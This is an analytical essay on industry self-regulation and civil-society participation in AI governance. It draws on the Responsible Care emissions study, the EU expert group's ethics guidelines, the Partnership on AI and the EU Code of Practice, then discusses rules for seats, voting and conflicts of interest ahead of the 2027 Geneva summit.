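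Pollution is easier to measure, and the best-known test of a voluntary scheme's effect on it concerns Responsible Care, which the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, launched in October 1989. Public opinion of chemical companies had collapsed during the 1980s, especially after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Nash studied the environmental codes of American trade associations and found that these codes emerged in industries that the public and government saw as untrustworthy or inherently unsafe.

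Every member of the association had to adopt Responsible Care, a programme of more than 100 management practices. Companies set their own targets, much as AI companies choose their own risk thresholds. The programme required members to keep reducing waste but set no minimum amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress each year, and no outsider had to verify it. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the time of the study the association had not expelled anyone for failing to comply.

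*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of the programme with non-members between 1987 and 1996. It used the reports of toxic chemical releases that American law requires from factories, and covered 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 companies. Of these companies, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each factory's emissions from its size and type of product, so a paint factory that released more than other paint factories of its size would count as dirty, even if it released far less than a large fibre plant. Finally, they combined the factories' results into a score for each company.

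The companies that joined were larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals than the rest, and they also polluted more than was normal for their sectors. Economists call this adverse selection, meaning that a scheme attracts the participants its organisers least want. A heavy polluter has the most to fear from campaigners and lawsuits, so it gains the most from appearing responsible. If nobody checks or punishes members, joining requires very little of it. Once it has joined, it faces less pressure and may do less to cut pollution. Membership also makes companies look alike, so outsiders find it harder to tell which ones are careful.

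Heavy polluters may also have had a better reason to join, since they had the most to learn from other members. Dirty companies did not later rush to join the programme, nor did clean ones rush to leave it.

A comparison of members with non-members suggests that Responsible Care did not work. After the programme began, non-members' annual rate of reduction in toxicity-weighted emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by about two. The difference remained when King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between companies. Because the whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, a member could still have cited its own falling emissions as proof that the programme worked.

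King and Lenox also tested how fast companies improved relative to their own sectors. Members again improved more slowly, but this result was no longer statistically significant after the same adjustment. They were therefore more confident that membership had brought no improvement than that it had made companies worse.

Other explanations are possible. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were. The programme may also have pushed non-members to improve by turning campaigners' attention to them, in which case the comparison would miss part of the programme's benefit. The study did not cover worker safety or accidents, which Responsible Care was also supposed to improve. It also does not show that members broke the rules, because a company could follow all the practices and still pollute more.

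King and Lenox suggested that such schemes need sanctions administered by "informed outsiders". They contrasted Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects American nuclear plants. The scholar Joseph Rees judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. It twice passed its findings to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Government enforcement is a plausible reason for the difference, but the nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition.

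The chemical industry later accepted some outside checking. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported the industry's reply that it had replaced its old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King claimed part of the credit, citing a federal report that said his research with Lenox had helped reform the industry's self-regulation programme. Outside verification makes the written rules stricter, but King and Lenox's emissions data end in 1996, so they cannot show whether it also reduced pollution.

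### How far this carries over to AI

The ecolabel results do not apply well to a civil-society group with a seat at a summit. An independent sponsor can be strict because it can withhold a label that companies want. A summit host could also refuse to let a company sign, but it usually wants the signature. The results apply better to an independent body that certified AI companies and did not need their approval. Even that body would have little power unless customers, insurers or governments cared about its certificate.

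The 40 shared initiatives resemble the summits more closely, and they suggest that besides a seat, outsiders need staff who understand the technical documents and a way to get a decision when companies object. Deciding who should have the seat is also harder in AI. MSI Integrity faced a similar problem with internet users, who are too numerous to represent, and suggested concentrating on those at greatest risk, such as people in repressive states whose emails a company might hand over. An AI scheme could do the same for workers whom an algorithm can dismiss, but this approach is less useful for a risk like an engineered pandemic, which would threaten everyone.

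AI also has far fewer companies than the chemical industry. The 20 that signed the Seoul commitments are too few for the kind of statistical comparison King and Lenox made. A small group might be easier to police, though, because members can watch one another and each suffers if another causes a disaster. Lenox (2004) noted in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. This could give careful AI companies a reason to press careless ones to improve. But AI companies compete much harder than nuclear operators did, and several have already cited their rivals when weakening a promise.

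Adverse selection may be less of a problem if a government picks the participants, as Britain did for the leaders' session at Bletchley. But a company can still join to improve its reputation and then do nothing, and the eight clauses of the Seoul commitments set no penalty for that.

MSI Integrity found that reforms in shared initiatives were often slow and took a lot of resources. This is a bigger problem in AI, where tests go out of date quickly. King lists a forum for making new rules, along with outside pressure and impartial checks, among the features that effective programmes share. An AI scheme would probably need to let outsiders update its tests without renegotiating the whole agreement.

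The measurement of harm is the hardest thing to copy. King and Lenox could study pollution because factories release it all the time and the law made them report it. They did not use accidents, which are too rare to be a good measure of a company's performance. The severe risks in the Seoul commitments present the same problem. Ten years without an AI-assisted biological attack would not show that a company had been careful, since a careless one would probably have the same record. More frequent harms, such as fraud or biased hiring decisions, could be counted if companies had to report them. For the severe risks, outsiders will have to rely mostly on the rules and on evidence that companies follow them, even though Responsible Care's members improved no faster than other companies despite its more than 100 management practices.

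## Three AI bodies that mixed companies with outsiders

Five technology companies founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 and invited rights groups to join. In 2018 the European Commission appointed an expert group to write AI ethics guidelines. In 2024 and 2025 close to 1,000 participants helped prepare an EU Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose AI models. Academics and civil-society groups took part in all three, and in each case some of them later complained that companies had too much control over the result.

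### The European Commission's expert group

The Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in June 2018 and chose its 52 members after a public call. Metzinger (2019), a philosopher at the University of Mainz who represented European universities in the group, counted 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and ten from civil society. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, counted 26 industry members, half the group, by including lobby associations. Metzinger's figures already add up to 52, so he presumably counted those associations under academia or civil society.

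The chairman, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, sat on the supervisory board of the software company SAP. The group's members included an SAP employee and the head of Digitaleurope, a lobby association that represented SAP among others. Only four members were ethics specialists. None was an academic expert on data protection, which Ursula Pachl of BEUC, the European consumer organisation, found remarkable because AI depends so heavily on data.

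Members drafted the guidelines themselves, an opportunity that no AI summit has offered outsiders. The strictest proposal came from Metzinger and a company employee, Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando. The group asked them to define "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. They held several workshops and drew up a list that included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that hide what they are.

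According to Metzinger, the industry members then pushed to remove the term from the whole document. Pachl told Klöver and Fanta that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of Digitaleurope, had made sure it was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

Some of the softening was visible by December 2018, when the group (AI HLEG) published a draft for consultation. The draft listed those four subjects under the heading "critical concerns", with a note that members had not agreed on the extent to which they were concerns. The final guidelines of April 2019 kept a list of concerns but dropped the words "red lines" and "non-negotiable". The table compares the December draft with the EU's 2024 AI Act.

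| Proposed red line | Draft guidelines, December 2018 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | The group supports the European Parliament's call for a common, legally binding position | Not covered, because the law exempts military uses |
| Scoring of citizens | A danger to freedom; developers should let people opt out | Banned where it leads to unjustified or unrelated penalties |
| Identification by face | A strong concern where neither the law nor core values clearly justify it | Live use by police in public places banned, with exceptions |
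| Hidden AI systems | People should know, or be able to find out, that they are dealing with a machine | Providers must make this clear unless it is obvious |

Metzinger's complaint that nothing in the guidelines was non-negotiable goes slightly too far. The final text treats human dignity as absolute and includes a rule that a system "should not proceed in that form" if nobody can find an ethically acceptable trade-off. Metzinger acknowledged in his March 2019 slides that such situations can exist. But the group had removed any agreement about which systems fell under the rule. A company selling facial recognition could accept the principle and maintain that its product involved an acceptable trade-off.

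The group also deleted a section on long-term risks from its December draft. The section had mentioned artificial consciousness, machines that make their own moral judgements, and general AI that improves itself without supervision. It called these scenarios speculative and perhaps very unlikely, but argued that the possible harm justified more research. Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if the section stayed, so industry was not the main obstacle in this case. The group replaced the section with a footnote recording the disagreement.

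Metzinger published an attack on the guidelines as soon as they came out. In excerpts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he calls them "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague", but also the best in the world on their subject. He said that talk of trustworthy AI was really about developing markets, and that ethics debates were decoration for an investment strategy. He used "ethics washing" to mean organising ethics debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. Because this definition concerns timing and motive, even a carefully written document could be part of ethics washing.

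Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, agreed with Metzinger about both the whitewashing and the document's merits. He had worked with Metzinger on passages that the group did not adopt, so he shared Metzinger's knowledge of the process and his disappointment.

#### The case for the guidelines

Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group at the Commission, gave the fullest defence of it in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. She argued that no stakeholder group could impose its views, because the rules called for consensus. Any member could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion, and none did. She also said that members often did not split into industry, academia and civil society on the most controversial subjects, and the dispute over long-term risks supports her account.

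Smuha also answered the charge of ethics washing. Many commenters on the December draft had said that it blurred the line between ethics and law. The group appointed a small legal task force to review the text, and added a statement that the guidelines were not meant to replace or deter regulation. She thought that critics who wanted binding guidelines should have complained to the Commission, which had asked for non-binding ones.

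This reply defends the members fairly, but it is a weaker defense of the Commission, which chose the mandate. The consensus rule also protected outsiders less than it might seem, because the procedure allowed a vote if consensus failed, and industry had half the seats by Klöver and Fanta's count. Everyone signed, but that is also hard to interpret. Metzinger believed the text was badly weakened but still better than anything in China or the United States, and someone who believes both may well sign.

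Two months later, in June 2019, the same experts published a stricter second report, with over 100 recommendations for governments and EU institutions. ALLAI's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI* lists among them a ban on mass-scale scoring of individuals and a call to define red lines with stakeholders. ALLAI's founders had belonged to the group and were proud of the result. Access Now, a digital-rights organisation outside the group, objected that the report's main aim was to spread AI as fast as possible, but welcomed the proposed scoring ban.

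The experts also asked the EU to consider compulsory traceability, auditing and advance checks for systems that can seriously affect people's lives. Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl, who disagreed about whether Europe needed stricter laws, had shared responsibility for drafting the report. It raised the option of binding rules even though one of the two was an industry lobbyist.

In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper on AI, which set out options ahead of legislation. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, Metzinger and another member, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, complained that officials had written the paper without direct input from the group and left members to read about it in the press. They concluded that the few ethicists among the 52 members had been "nothing but a fig leaf". They praised the plan to assess some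 AI products before sale but objected to limiting it to high-risk sectors. They also noted that autonomous weapons were no longer part of the discussion.

The guidelines nevertheless influenced the EU AI Act. Its *Recital 27* lists the group's seven principles, including human oversight, transparency and privacy, and describes them as non-binding. A recital explains a law but creates no duties by itself, so the Act's articles are more important evidence. They require human oversight, record-keeping and technical robustness for high-risk systems, all recognisable versions of the group's recommendations.

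Three of the four red lines in the table also later became legal limits in some form. The group cannot take sole credit, since the European Parliament and campaigners had pressed for similar limits, but this is evidence against the idea that the guidelines prevented regulation. It is less clear whether they delayed it. Klöver and Fanta found that the group had suspended its discussion of laws in November 2018 because it feared missing the deadline for the guidelines. The suspension caused a delay of some months. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and nobody can say how much earlier it would have done so without an ethics phase.

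### The Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI themselves, with no intermediary like the Commission between them and campaigners. They set it up as a non-profit to develop good practice, inform the public and support useful applications of AI. Its first two co-chairs came from Microsoft and DeepMind. The early board had equal numbers of company representatives and outsiders, and organisations such as the American Civil Liberties Union and Human Rights Watch became members.

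A board split equally between companies and outsiders gave the outsiders a say over the Partnership's publications, but not over its member companies. The Partnership could recommend a practice, and each company decided whether to adopt it. A rights group that wanted companies to change their behaviour still had to persuade them, much as it would have outside the Partnership.

Access Now left the Partnership on AI in 2020. Green quotes its explanation that there was "an increasingly smaller role for civil society to play" in the Partnership. Access Now also said it had not found that the Partnership changed its member companies' attitudes. Green agrees that the civil-society partners do not appear to have had significant influence. Other outside members had told researchers that their presence seemed mainly to make the organisation look legitimate.

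These are members' judgements rather than measurements. Access Now could see how companies behaved in meetings, but it may not have known about changes inside the companies. A proper test would check whether the companies applied particular recommendations to their products, and compare those companies with firms that never joined.

Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked in an AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab, argued more broadly in The Intercept in December 2019 that companies had promoted the whole discussion of "ethical AI", partly through the Partnership, to avoid legal restrictions. In his account, companies could accept voluntary principles and moderate laws that required technical adjustments without threatening profits, but they wanted to prevent laws that restricted or banned a technology.

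In 2019, the Partnership on AI published a report on the risk-assessment tools that American criminal courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a hearing. Its staff drew on members' views and concluded that courts should not use the existing tools to automate decisions about jailing people before trial. The report also set out ten requirements for any tool that courts did use.

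A defender of the Partnership can point out that it advised against relying on a technology even though technology companies founded it. But the best-known tools came from firms outside the Partnership, so the advice did its founders little harm. The ten requirements also fit Ochigame's description of moderate regulation, because they leave room for an improved product, whereas an abolitionist would want no product at all. However, detailed requirements give a defence lawyer something to use in court, unlike a call for abolition that a legislature ignores.

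The Partnership's own case rests on practical work that rivals and critics can do together, including a public database of AI incidents and guidance on synthetic media and on releasing large models. Its chief executive now makes some of the same complaints as campaigners. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026), which she wrote before a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026, criticised the image of heads of state and technology executives at a G7 table while everyone else looked on. It called for an open, international scientific consensus and for stronger links between the institutes that evaluate AI. She was also co-leading the Geneva session on safe and trustworthy AI. The Partnership's support for wider participation in meetings run by others has some value, but it does not answer Access Now's complaint about the companies inside the Partnership.

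### The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The EU's Code of Practice started with an advantage over both of these bodies because it was meant to explain how to comply with a law. The AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, and further duties on those whose models pose "systemic risk", roughly the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act states many of these duties in general terms and provides for a code to fill in the details.

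The Commission's AI Office opened participation to developers, other businesses, academics, rights-holders and civil society, and close to 1,000 joined. It divided the work among four groups and appointed 13 independent experts, many of them academics, as chairs and vice-chairs. Yoshua Bengio, who also led the scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley, chaired the group on technical safeguards. The chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text. Participants sent written comments and attended online meetings but did not negotiate the wording with one another.

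The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The final text appeared on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

#### How discrimination left the main list of risks

The safety chapter lists risks that every signatory with a sufficiently capable model must assess. In November 2024 the chairs proposed six: cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, the automation of AI research, manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. Discrimination was still on the main list in December.

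In March 2025 the chairs moved it to a separate list of risks for companies to consider. Four risks remained compulsory: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Civil-society groups protested that companies could now treat damage to fundamental rights as optional. Reporters Without Borders left the process, complaining that the draft neglected the public's right to reliable information.

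The final Code still requires every such signatory to assess those four risks. It also requires companies to look for other systemic risks, and it lists discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression among the subjects to consider. A company must therefore consider these subjects, but it can conclude that discrimination, for example, is not a systemic risk of its model. This requirement is stronger than the March wording but weaker than the November list.

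Company pressure may explain the change, but so may the wording of the Act, which ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A small, old model can discriminate against job applicants as badly as a new one, whereas helping to design a pathogen probably requires advanced capabilities. But the Act also counts harm to fundamental rights as a possible systemic risk, so the chairs could have read it either way. The drafts don't show which argument persuaded them.

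#### Who had access, and who signed

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two organisations that monitor lobbying, complained in April 2025 that the developers had privileged access. Model providers had dedicated workshops with the chairs. In the larger meetings, other participants mostly submitted questions through an online tool and voted for one another's questions with emojis. The two organisations argued that this unequal access had helped large technology companies weaken the Code.

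Separate meetings have a legitimate use, because developers have to carry out the measures and might not describe their security or test methods in front of competitors. The Act also treats the groups unequally, since it lets the AI Office invite providers to "participate" in drawing up a code while civil society and academics may "support" the process. But confidentiality does not explain why campaigners could not have had equally long meetings of their own with the chairs. The complaint came before the final text, so it is better evidence about access than about how that access affected the text.

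Companies were unhappy as well. Several objected that the drafts went beyond the Act, and Meta refused to sign the final version. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and contained measures far outside the Act's scope. Google signed but warned that the Code and the Act could slow AI development in Europe. xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter. Other signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

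Companies complain about demanding drafts partly to get easier ones, and campaigners complain about lenient drafts partly to get stricter ones. Their complaints would probably have been similar whether the Code was good or bad, so criticism from both sides doesn't show that it was about right.

### How outsiders lend credit without gaining influence

Under a consensus rule, as Metzinger's group shows, a single determined objection can remove a proposed ban, which suits anyone who wants a shorter text. Suppose that each of 26 industry members independently has a 90 per cent chance of accepting a red line. The chance that all 26 accept it is 0.9²⁶, or about 6 per cent. With five such members it would be 59 per cent. Real members influence one another and often trade concessions, so the true figures would differ, but a large group can still be very unlikely to agree on anything strict, even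 when each member is likely to accept it.

Outsiders have the same veto, but it is less useful to them because they can't use it to add a missing sentence, only to block a bad one. Metzinger wanted certain sentences included. His remaining option was to threaten to withhold his signature from the whole document, much as Dignum and Floridi had threatened to withdraw. That threat works best for a member who would be content with no agreement, but Metzinger thought the guidelines were worth having.

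The number of participants from each group matters less where independent chairs write the text, because an hour with a chair can give more influence than 50 places in an online meeting. Model providers were a small minority of the participants in the Code, so a count of seats would suggest that outsiders dominated it. A host that wants to appear balanced can therefore publish an impressive list of participants without revealing who met whom.

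Lack of time makes this worse. The expert group had six months to produce a first draft and three more to revise it, while also preparing its second report. Members met in person nine times. They had hoped to test the practical checklist in a few real cases before publishing it, but ran out of time. Participants in the drafting of the Code had two weeks to comment on the November text. The same deadline is easier for a large developer, which can assign lawyers, engineers and lobbyists to it, than for a small rights group, where one person may be responsible for AI, privacy and the next grant application.

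The host also decides which critics to admit, and a body with a few well-known dissenters looks more credible than one with none. Metzinger, who had seen the Commission ignore much of the group's advice, called this a fig leaf, but dissenters can add credibility even when the host invites them in good faith. The Commission may have wanted ethicists' advice in 2018 and had other priorities by 2020.

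The published text carries the members' names, so an outsider who loses an argument in private still makes the result more credible in public. All 52 experts had signed the guidelines. The first page warned that not every member agreed with every statement, but few readers of a press release would see that warning. Metzinger tried to reduce that credibility by writing an article, and Access Now by resigning. Both tactics work mainly once. A member who resigns can no longer object to the next draft, and the organisation can often find a more agreeable replacement.

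A formal dissent attached to the guidelines, which every member had the right to write, would have been harder to overlook than either. If Metzinger and Pachl had used one to list the proposed red lines and explain who opposed them, the Commission would have had to publish the rejected alternative alongside its compromise. But they might have lost the goodwill they needed for the June report, which turned out stricter than the guidelines.

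### What the law changed

The Code shared several of these weaknesses. The AI Office selected the chairs, the deadlines were short, and providers had better access than anyone else. It differed in that a company still had legal duties if it walked away from the Code.

At Seoul, companies had leverage because the host had no alternative if they refused to sign. The AI Act allowed the Commission to impose common rules if the Code was not ready by August 2025 or was inadequate. Meta could refuse to sign, but it still has to show that its general-purpose models comply with the Act, and the Commission warned that companies outside the Code could face more requests for information. In the invented example of a company considering a commitment, not signing carried no burden. Here it may be nearly as burdensome as signing, which gives companies a reason to join even a fairly demanding code.

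A law also gives outsiders something to appeal to when they lose. Campaigners who objected to the March draft could argue that it was inconsistent with the Act's definition of systemic risk, which mentions fundamental rights. Metzinger could appeal only to his own view of what ethics required, and members who disagreed with it were not contradicting any law.

The same legal force gives developers more reason to lobby over the drafting, which may be why they put so much effort into the document even though signing it was voluntary.

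The Commission has been able to enforce these duties, including with fines, since August 2026. It had said that it would supervise signatories mainly by checking whether they follow the Code, and that during the first year it would work with those that had not yet implemented everything. After two months, it is too early to judge how strict enforcement will be. But if a developer decides that discrimination is not a systemic risk of its model, the Commission can demand the reasoning and reject it, a power no one at the AI summits has had over how a company interprets its own promise.

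## Rules for seats, agendas and conflicts of interest

A summit host writes the rules of its own meeting, though it cannot fine companies as the European Commission now can. The host decides who picks the participants, who can edit the text, how to count support, and what people with a stake in the result have to declare. Other international bodies have tried most of the options, so a host can see roughly what the drawbacks of each are.

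### Choosing the participants

When the host government chooses whom to invite, selection is quick and the meeting stays small enough for real negotiation. The government can also leave out its most awkward critics without explaining why.

The alternative is to let each group choose its own representatives. In 2014 Brazil hosted NETmundial, a conference in São Paulo on internet governance. Networks of businesses, campaigners, academics and engineers nominated people for its organising committees. A host that accepts these nominations can no longer veto critics. But self-selection favours organisations that already know one another and have staff to spare for committee work. A union of warehouse workers in Nairobi may never hear that nominations are open. Companies can also set up friendly non-profits and put them forward as civil society, so somebody still has to decide who belongs to which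 group.

The United Nations used an open call for its scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. Anyone with relevant expertise could apply for one of 40 places. The Secretary-General proposed a list and the General Assembly appointed the members, who serve as individuals and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two members can share a nationality or an employer. An open call reaches people outside the usual networks, and the limit on employers stops one company from taking a block of seats. However, the process is slow, and officials and governments still make the final choice. It also works better for a panel that assesses evidence than for a negotiation, where campaigners need a representative who answers to them.

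None of these methods reaches people who belong to no organisation. At the time of the Bletchley summit, Connected by Data, which helped to coordinate the open letter to Rishi Sunak, ran a People's Panel on AI with 11 members of the public. The panel followed the AI Fringe, a set of public events held alongside the summit, then published a verdict and recommendations. Jeni Tennison, who runs Connected by Data, described the panel in the Deccan Herald as representative. Eleven people can bring a range of experience, but they are too few to represent a whole country. If organisers drew 11 names at random, there would be a 31 per cent chance (0.9¹¹) that a minority making up a tenth of the population had no member on the panel. The panel also had no place in the summit, so ministers were free to ignore it.

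### Setting the agenda and publishing the draft

NETmundial is also the best-known precedent for opening the drafting of a text to the public. The organisers asked for written contributions, received more than 180, and wrote a draft from them. They put the draft online, where anyone could comment on individual paragraphs. At the conference, participants queued at separate microphones for governments, business, civil society, and academics and engineers, and the chairs called on each queue in turn. Other participants could watch the drafters work.

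This gave outsiders a say in the topics as well as the wording, because the draft was based on their submissions. Published comments also let journalists check whether a company asked for a change that appears in the next draft, such as replacing "must" with "may".

Ten years later, a second conference in São Paulo produced the São Paulo Multistakeholder Guidelines, which give advice on running such processes. They cover every stage, from defining the problem and finding the people it affects to drafting, taking comments and reporting results. They recommend that organisers correct for power differences between participants, since equal speaking time is worth less to a group that cannot afford a lawyer. The guidelines are voluntary, so a host can praise them without following them.

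Open drafting takes time and staff. A consultation that attracts a thousand comments is useless unless officials read them. Large companies can afford to comment on every line, but a host can limit that advantage by replying to arguments instead of counting submissions. American federal agencies have to answer significant comments before they issue a regulation, which is one reason their regulations take so long. A summit text creates no legal duties, so a table listing the main proposals, with a sentence on why the host accepted or rejected each, would probably be enough. Some participants will also speak less frankly in public, so an employee who knows about a fault in her company's tests needs a confidential channel.

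### Counting support

Suppose 100 delegates vote on a clause that would require companies to publish the results of their safety tests. The numbers are invented.

| Group | Delegates | Share in favour | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 60 | 10% | 6 |
| Governments | 20 | 80% | 16 |
| Academics | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| Civil society | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| Total | 100 | | 40 |

Whether the clause passes depends on the voting rule, even when the delegates' opinions stay the same. If each delegate has one vote, the clause gets 40 per cent support and fails. If each group has equal weight, support is the average of the four groups' percentages, (10 + 80 + 90 + 90) ÷ 4 = 67.5 per cent, and the clause passes. If every group has to agree, the companies block it.

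The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies wood from well-managed forests, divides its members into economic, social and environmental chambers. Each chamber has a third of the votes, however many members it has, and splits them equally between members from richer and poorer countries. A motion passes only with a majority in every chamber, which protects campaigners from a deal between the other two chambers but also gives the economic chamber a veto. Greenpeace International, one of the founders, left in 2018, complaining that the standards did not reliably protect forests where governance was weak.

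When groups have equal weight, the dispute shifts to how they are defined. If a host merged academics and civil society into one group in the invented vote, support would fall to 60 per cent. If it split the companies into developers and business customers, each with 10 per cent in favour, support would be 56 per cent. Under a two-thirds rule, either change would defeat a clause that passes with four groups. A host should therefore define the groups before anyone knows what the first vote will be about.

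Because companies sign voluntarily, a strict clause can also win the vote but get few signatures. If only the companies that voted for it signed, it would cover six of the 60. A weaker clause with 60 per cent support among companies would cover 36. If the strict clause cut risk by ten units at each signatory and the weaker one cut it by one, the strict clause would reduce total risk more (60 units against 36), assuming its six signatories were typical. It would achieve very little if they were small firms with harmless models.

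A vote would still be informative if the host published the result by group. Readers could see, for example, that nine in ten companies had opposed disclosure, whereas an ordinary summit text shows only what everyone could accept.

### Declaring interests and stepping aside

Disclosure is the easiest rule to adopt. For the 2023 UN climate conference in Dubai, the organisers began to require participants to state their affiliation when they registered. Campaigners used the published list to count at least 2,456 people with ties to the fossil fuel industry, nearly four times the number they had counted the year before. The conference was much larger and the data were better, so the increase does not measure a change in lobbying. The rule did not exclude anyone, and an affiliation can leave out relevant interests. A professor's badge, for example, shows her university but not the company that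 pays for her laboratory. At an AI summit, a useful registration form would also require participants to disclose their funding, shares and recent employment.

Recusal goes further by requiring a person with a conflict to leave part of the work to others. The World Health Organization (WHO) asks the experts who write its guidelines to declare their interests, and it can exclude them from a discussion, a vote or the whole panel. This works when there are enough other experts, but few people outside the companies have trained a frontier model, so an AI panel that excluded everyone with company ties would lose much of its practical knowledge. A narrower rule would let a developer's engineer explain how a test works but not vote on whether her employer has to run it.

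Officials have interests too. A minister who is negotiating with a company over a data centre could ask a colleague to handle the talks on that company's safety promises, and could publish a list of meetings with signatories.

### Companies in the drafting room

The strictest precedent comes from tobacco. Article 5.3 of the WHO's tobacco convention, a treaty in force since 2005, requires governments to protect their health policies from the industry's commercial interests. Under guidelines adopted in 2008, governments should meet tobacco companies only when necessary to regulate them, and should do so openly. They should also keep industry employees off bodies that set tobacco policy and refuse to accept any voluntary code written by the industry as a substitute for law.

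The guidelines assume that the tobacco industry's interests and public health cannot be reconciled. Governments want people to use AI, and few believe the same of the AI industry. They also need developers' help to test a model, whereas they can raise a cigarette tax without knowing how a factory works. The convention supports laws that bind companies whether or not they agree, while a summit commitment covers only the companies that sign it.

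| Arrangement | Precedent | Main benefit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies draft with everyone else | Forest Stewardship Council, NETmundial | Engineers can correct unworkable wording at once, in front of critics | Companies can dilute or block a clause |
| Companies have a separate track | The developers' workshops for the EU Code of Practice | They can discuss security and trade secrets | Others cannot hear or answer what they ask for |
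| Companies stay out of drafting | Tobacco convention | The first draft starts from what the public needs | The text may be impractical, and companies may not sign |

A host can use different arrangements for different texts. Governments sign their own declaration and lose little by writing it without companies. For company commitments, the best compromise is probably to let governments and independent experts write the first draft, then let companies object publicly in writing. A company could still refuse to sign, but it would have to identify the sentence it objects to and give a reason. Clauses about protecting model weights or testing for biological weapons need to be negotiated privately, but the host could still publish who attended and any wording changes they requested.

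### Travel money and dissent

People invited to a summit need to be able to attend. The Global Network Initiative reported in June 2026 that participants at its workshop on the next summit most consistently asked for dedicated travel funding and help with visas. They also asked for translated materials and remote sessions that work across time zones.

Free entry makes it easier for civil-society groups to attend. The International Telecommunication Union charged for admission to its 2026 AI for Good summit in Geneva but exempted civil-society delegations, according to ITU's *Side event AI4Good Global Summit* (2026). A group from Nairobi would still have to pay for flights and a hotel. A host that pays for travel gains influence over the groups it funds, and some critics may soften their remarks to get invited again. A fund run by an outside body with published criteria would reduce that risk,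 though it would take some administration. Visas are harder to solve, because an organiser can write a letter of support but the immigration authorities decide.

Dissenting statements are easy to allow. At the end of NETmundial, Russia and Cuba objected to the final text, and civil-society groups told the closing session that it was too weak on surveillance. The chair adopted it anyway. Allowing dissent meant that one objector could not hold up everyone else, and an outsider could stay in the process without appearing to approve of the result. Hosts dislike printing dissents alongside the text because it makes participants look less united. Companies could also dissent, and might take credit for attending while formally rejecting the only demanding clause, but readers would at least know which clause they had rejected.

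### What Hickok and colleagues think is wrong with the summits

In March 2026 Hickok and colleagues set out four faults in how the summits work. The summits have no secretariat or governing framework, so campaigners cannot plan or raise money years ahead. Nobody tracks whether participants keep their promises. Outside contributions have no defined route into the official text, so consultation happens at the last minute. Engagement remains limited, and fewer people from Africa, Asia and Latin America may take part once the summit returns to Europe.

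They concede that India created more space for civil society than earlier hosts did, but write that the terms of inclusion "weren't negotiated; they were granted". They propose "mingled tracks", sessions in which governments, companies and civil society work through the same question together instead of speaking on separate panels. They recommend the São Paulo guidelines as a model.

The four faults need different remedies. A host can publish a draft or fund travel without anyone's permission, but creating a secretariat takes several governments. Merging the tracks would let companies join discussions that governments now hold alone, which could make company influence worse unless the host adds rules on conflicts of interest.

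Hickok and colleagues have an interest in whether hosts follow their advice. They belong to MAP-AI, a project that organises civil-society input to the summits and would have more to do if hosts agreed. The workshop reported by the Global Network Initiative reached similar conclusions, but it was part of the same project, so it is not independent support.

### Plans for Geneva 2027

At a UN meeting in July 2026, Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister whose department leads the preparations, called for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process in AI governance (Swissinfo, *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance*, 2026). The arrangements so far partly meet that aim, but the most important rules are still undecided.

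The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (August 2026) is the clearest official account of the government's plans. The Council appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, as its delegate for overall coordination. It put the cost of the main event at about 6 million francs and set two priorities, AI as a driver of prosperity and the trustworthy, safe use of AI. Gianotti is a scientist and does not come from an AI company, which may reassure academics. But her task is to carry out the government's objectives, so she is not an independent chair like those who wrote the EU Code.

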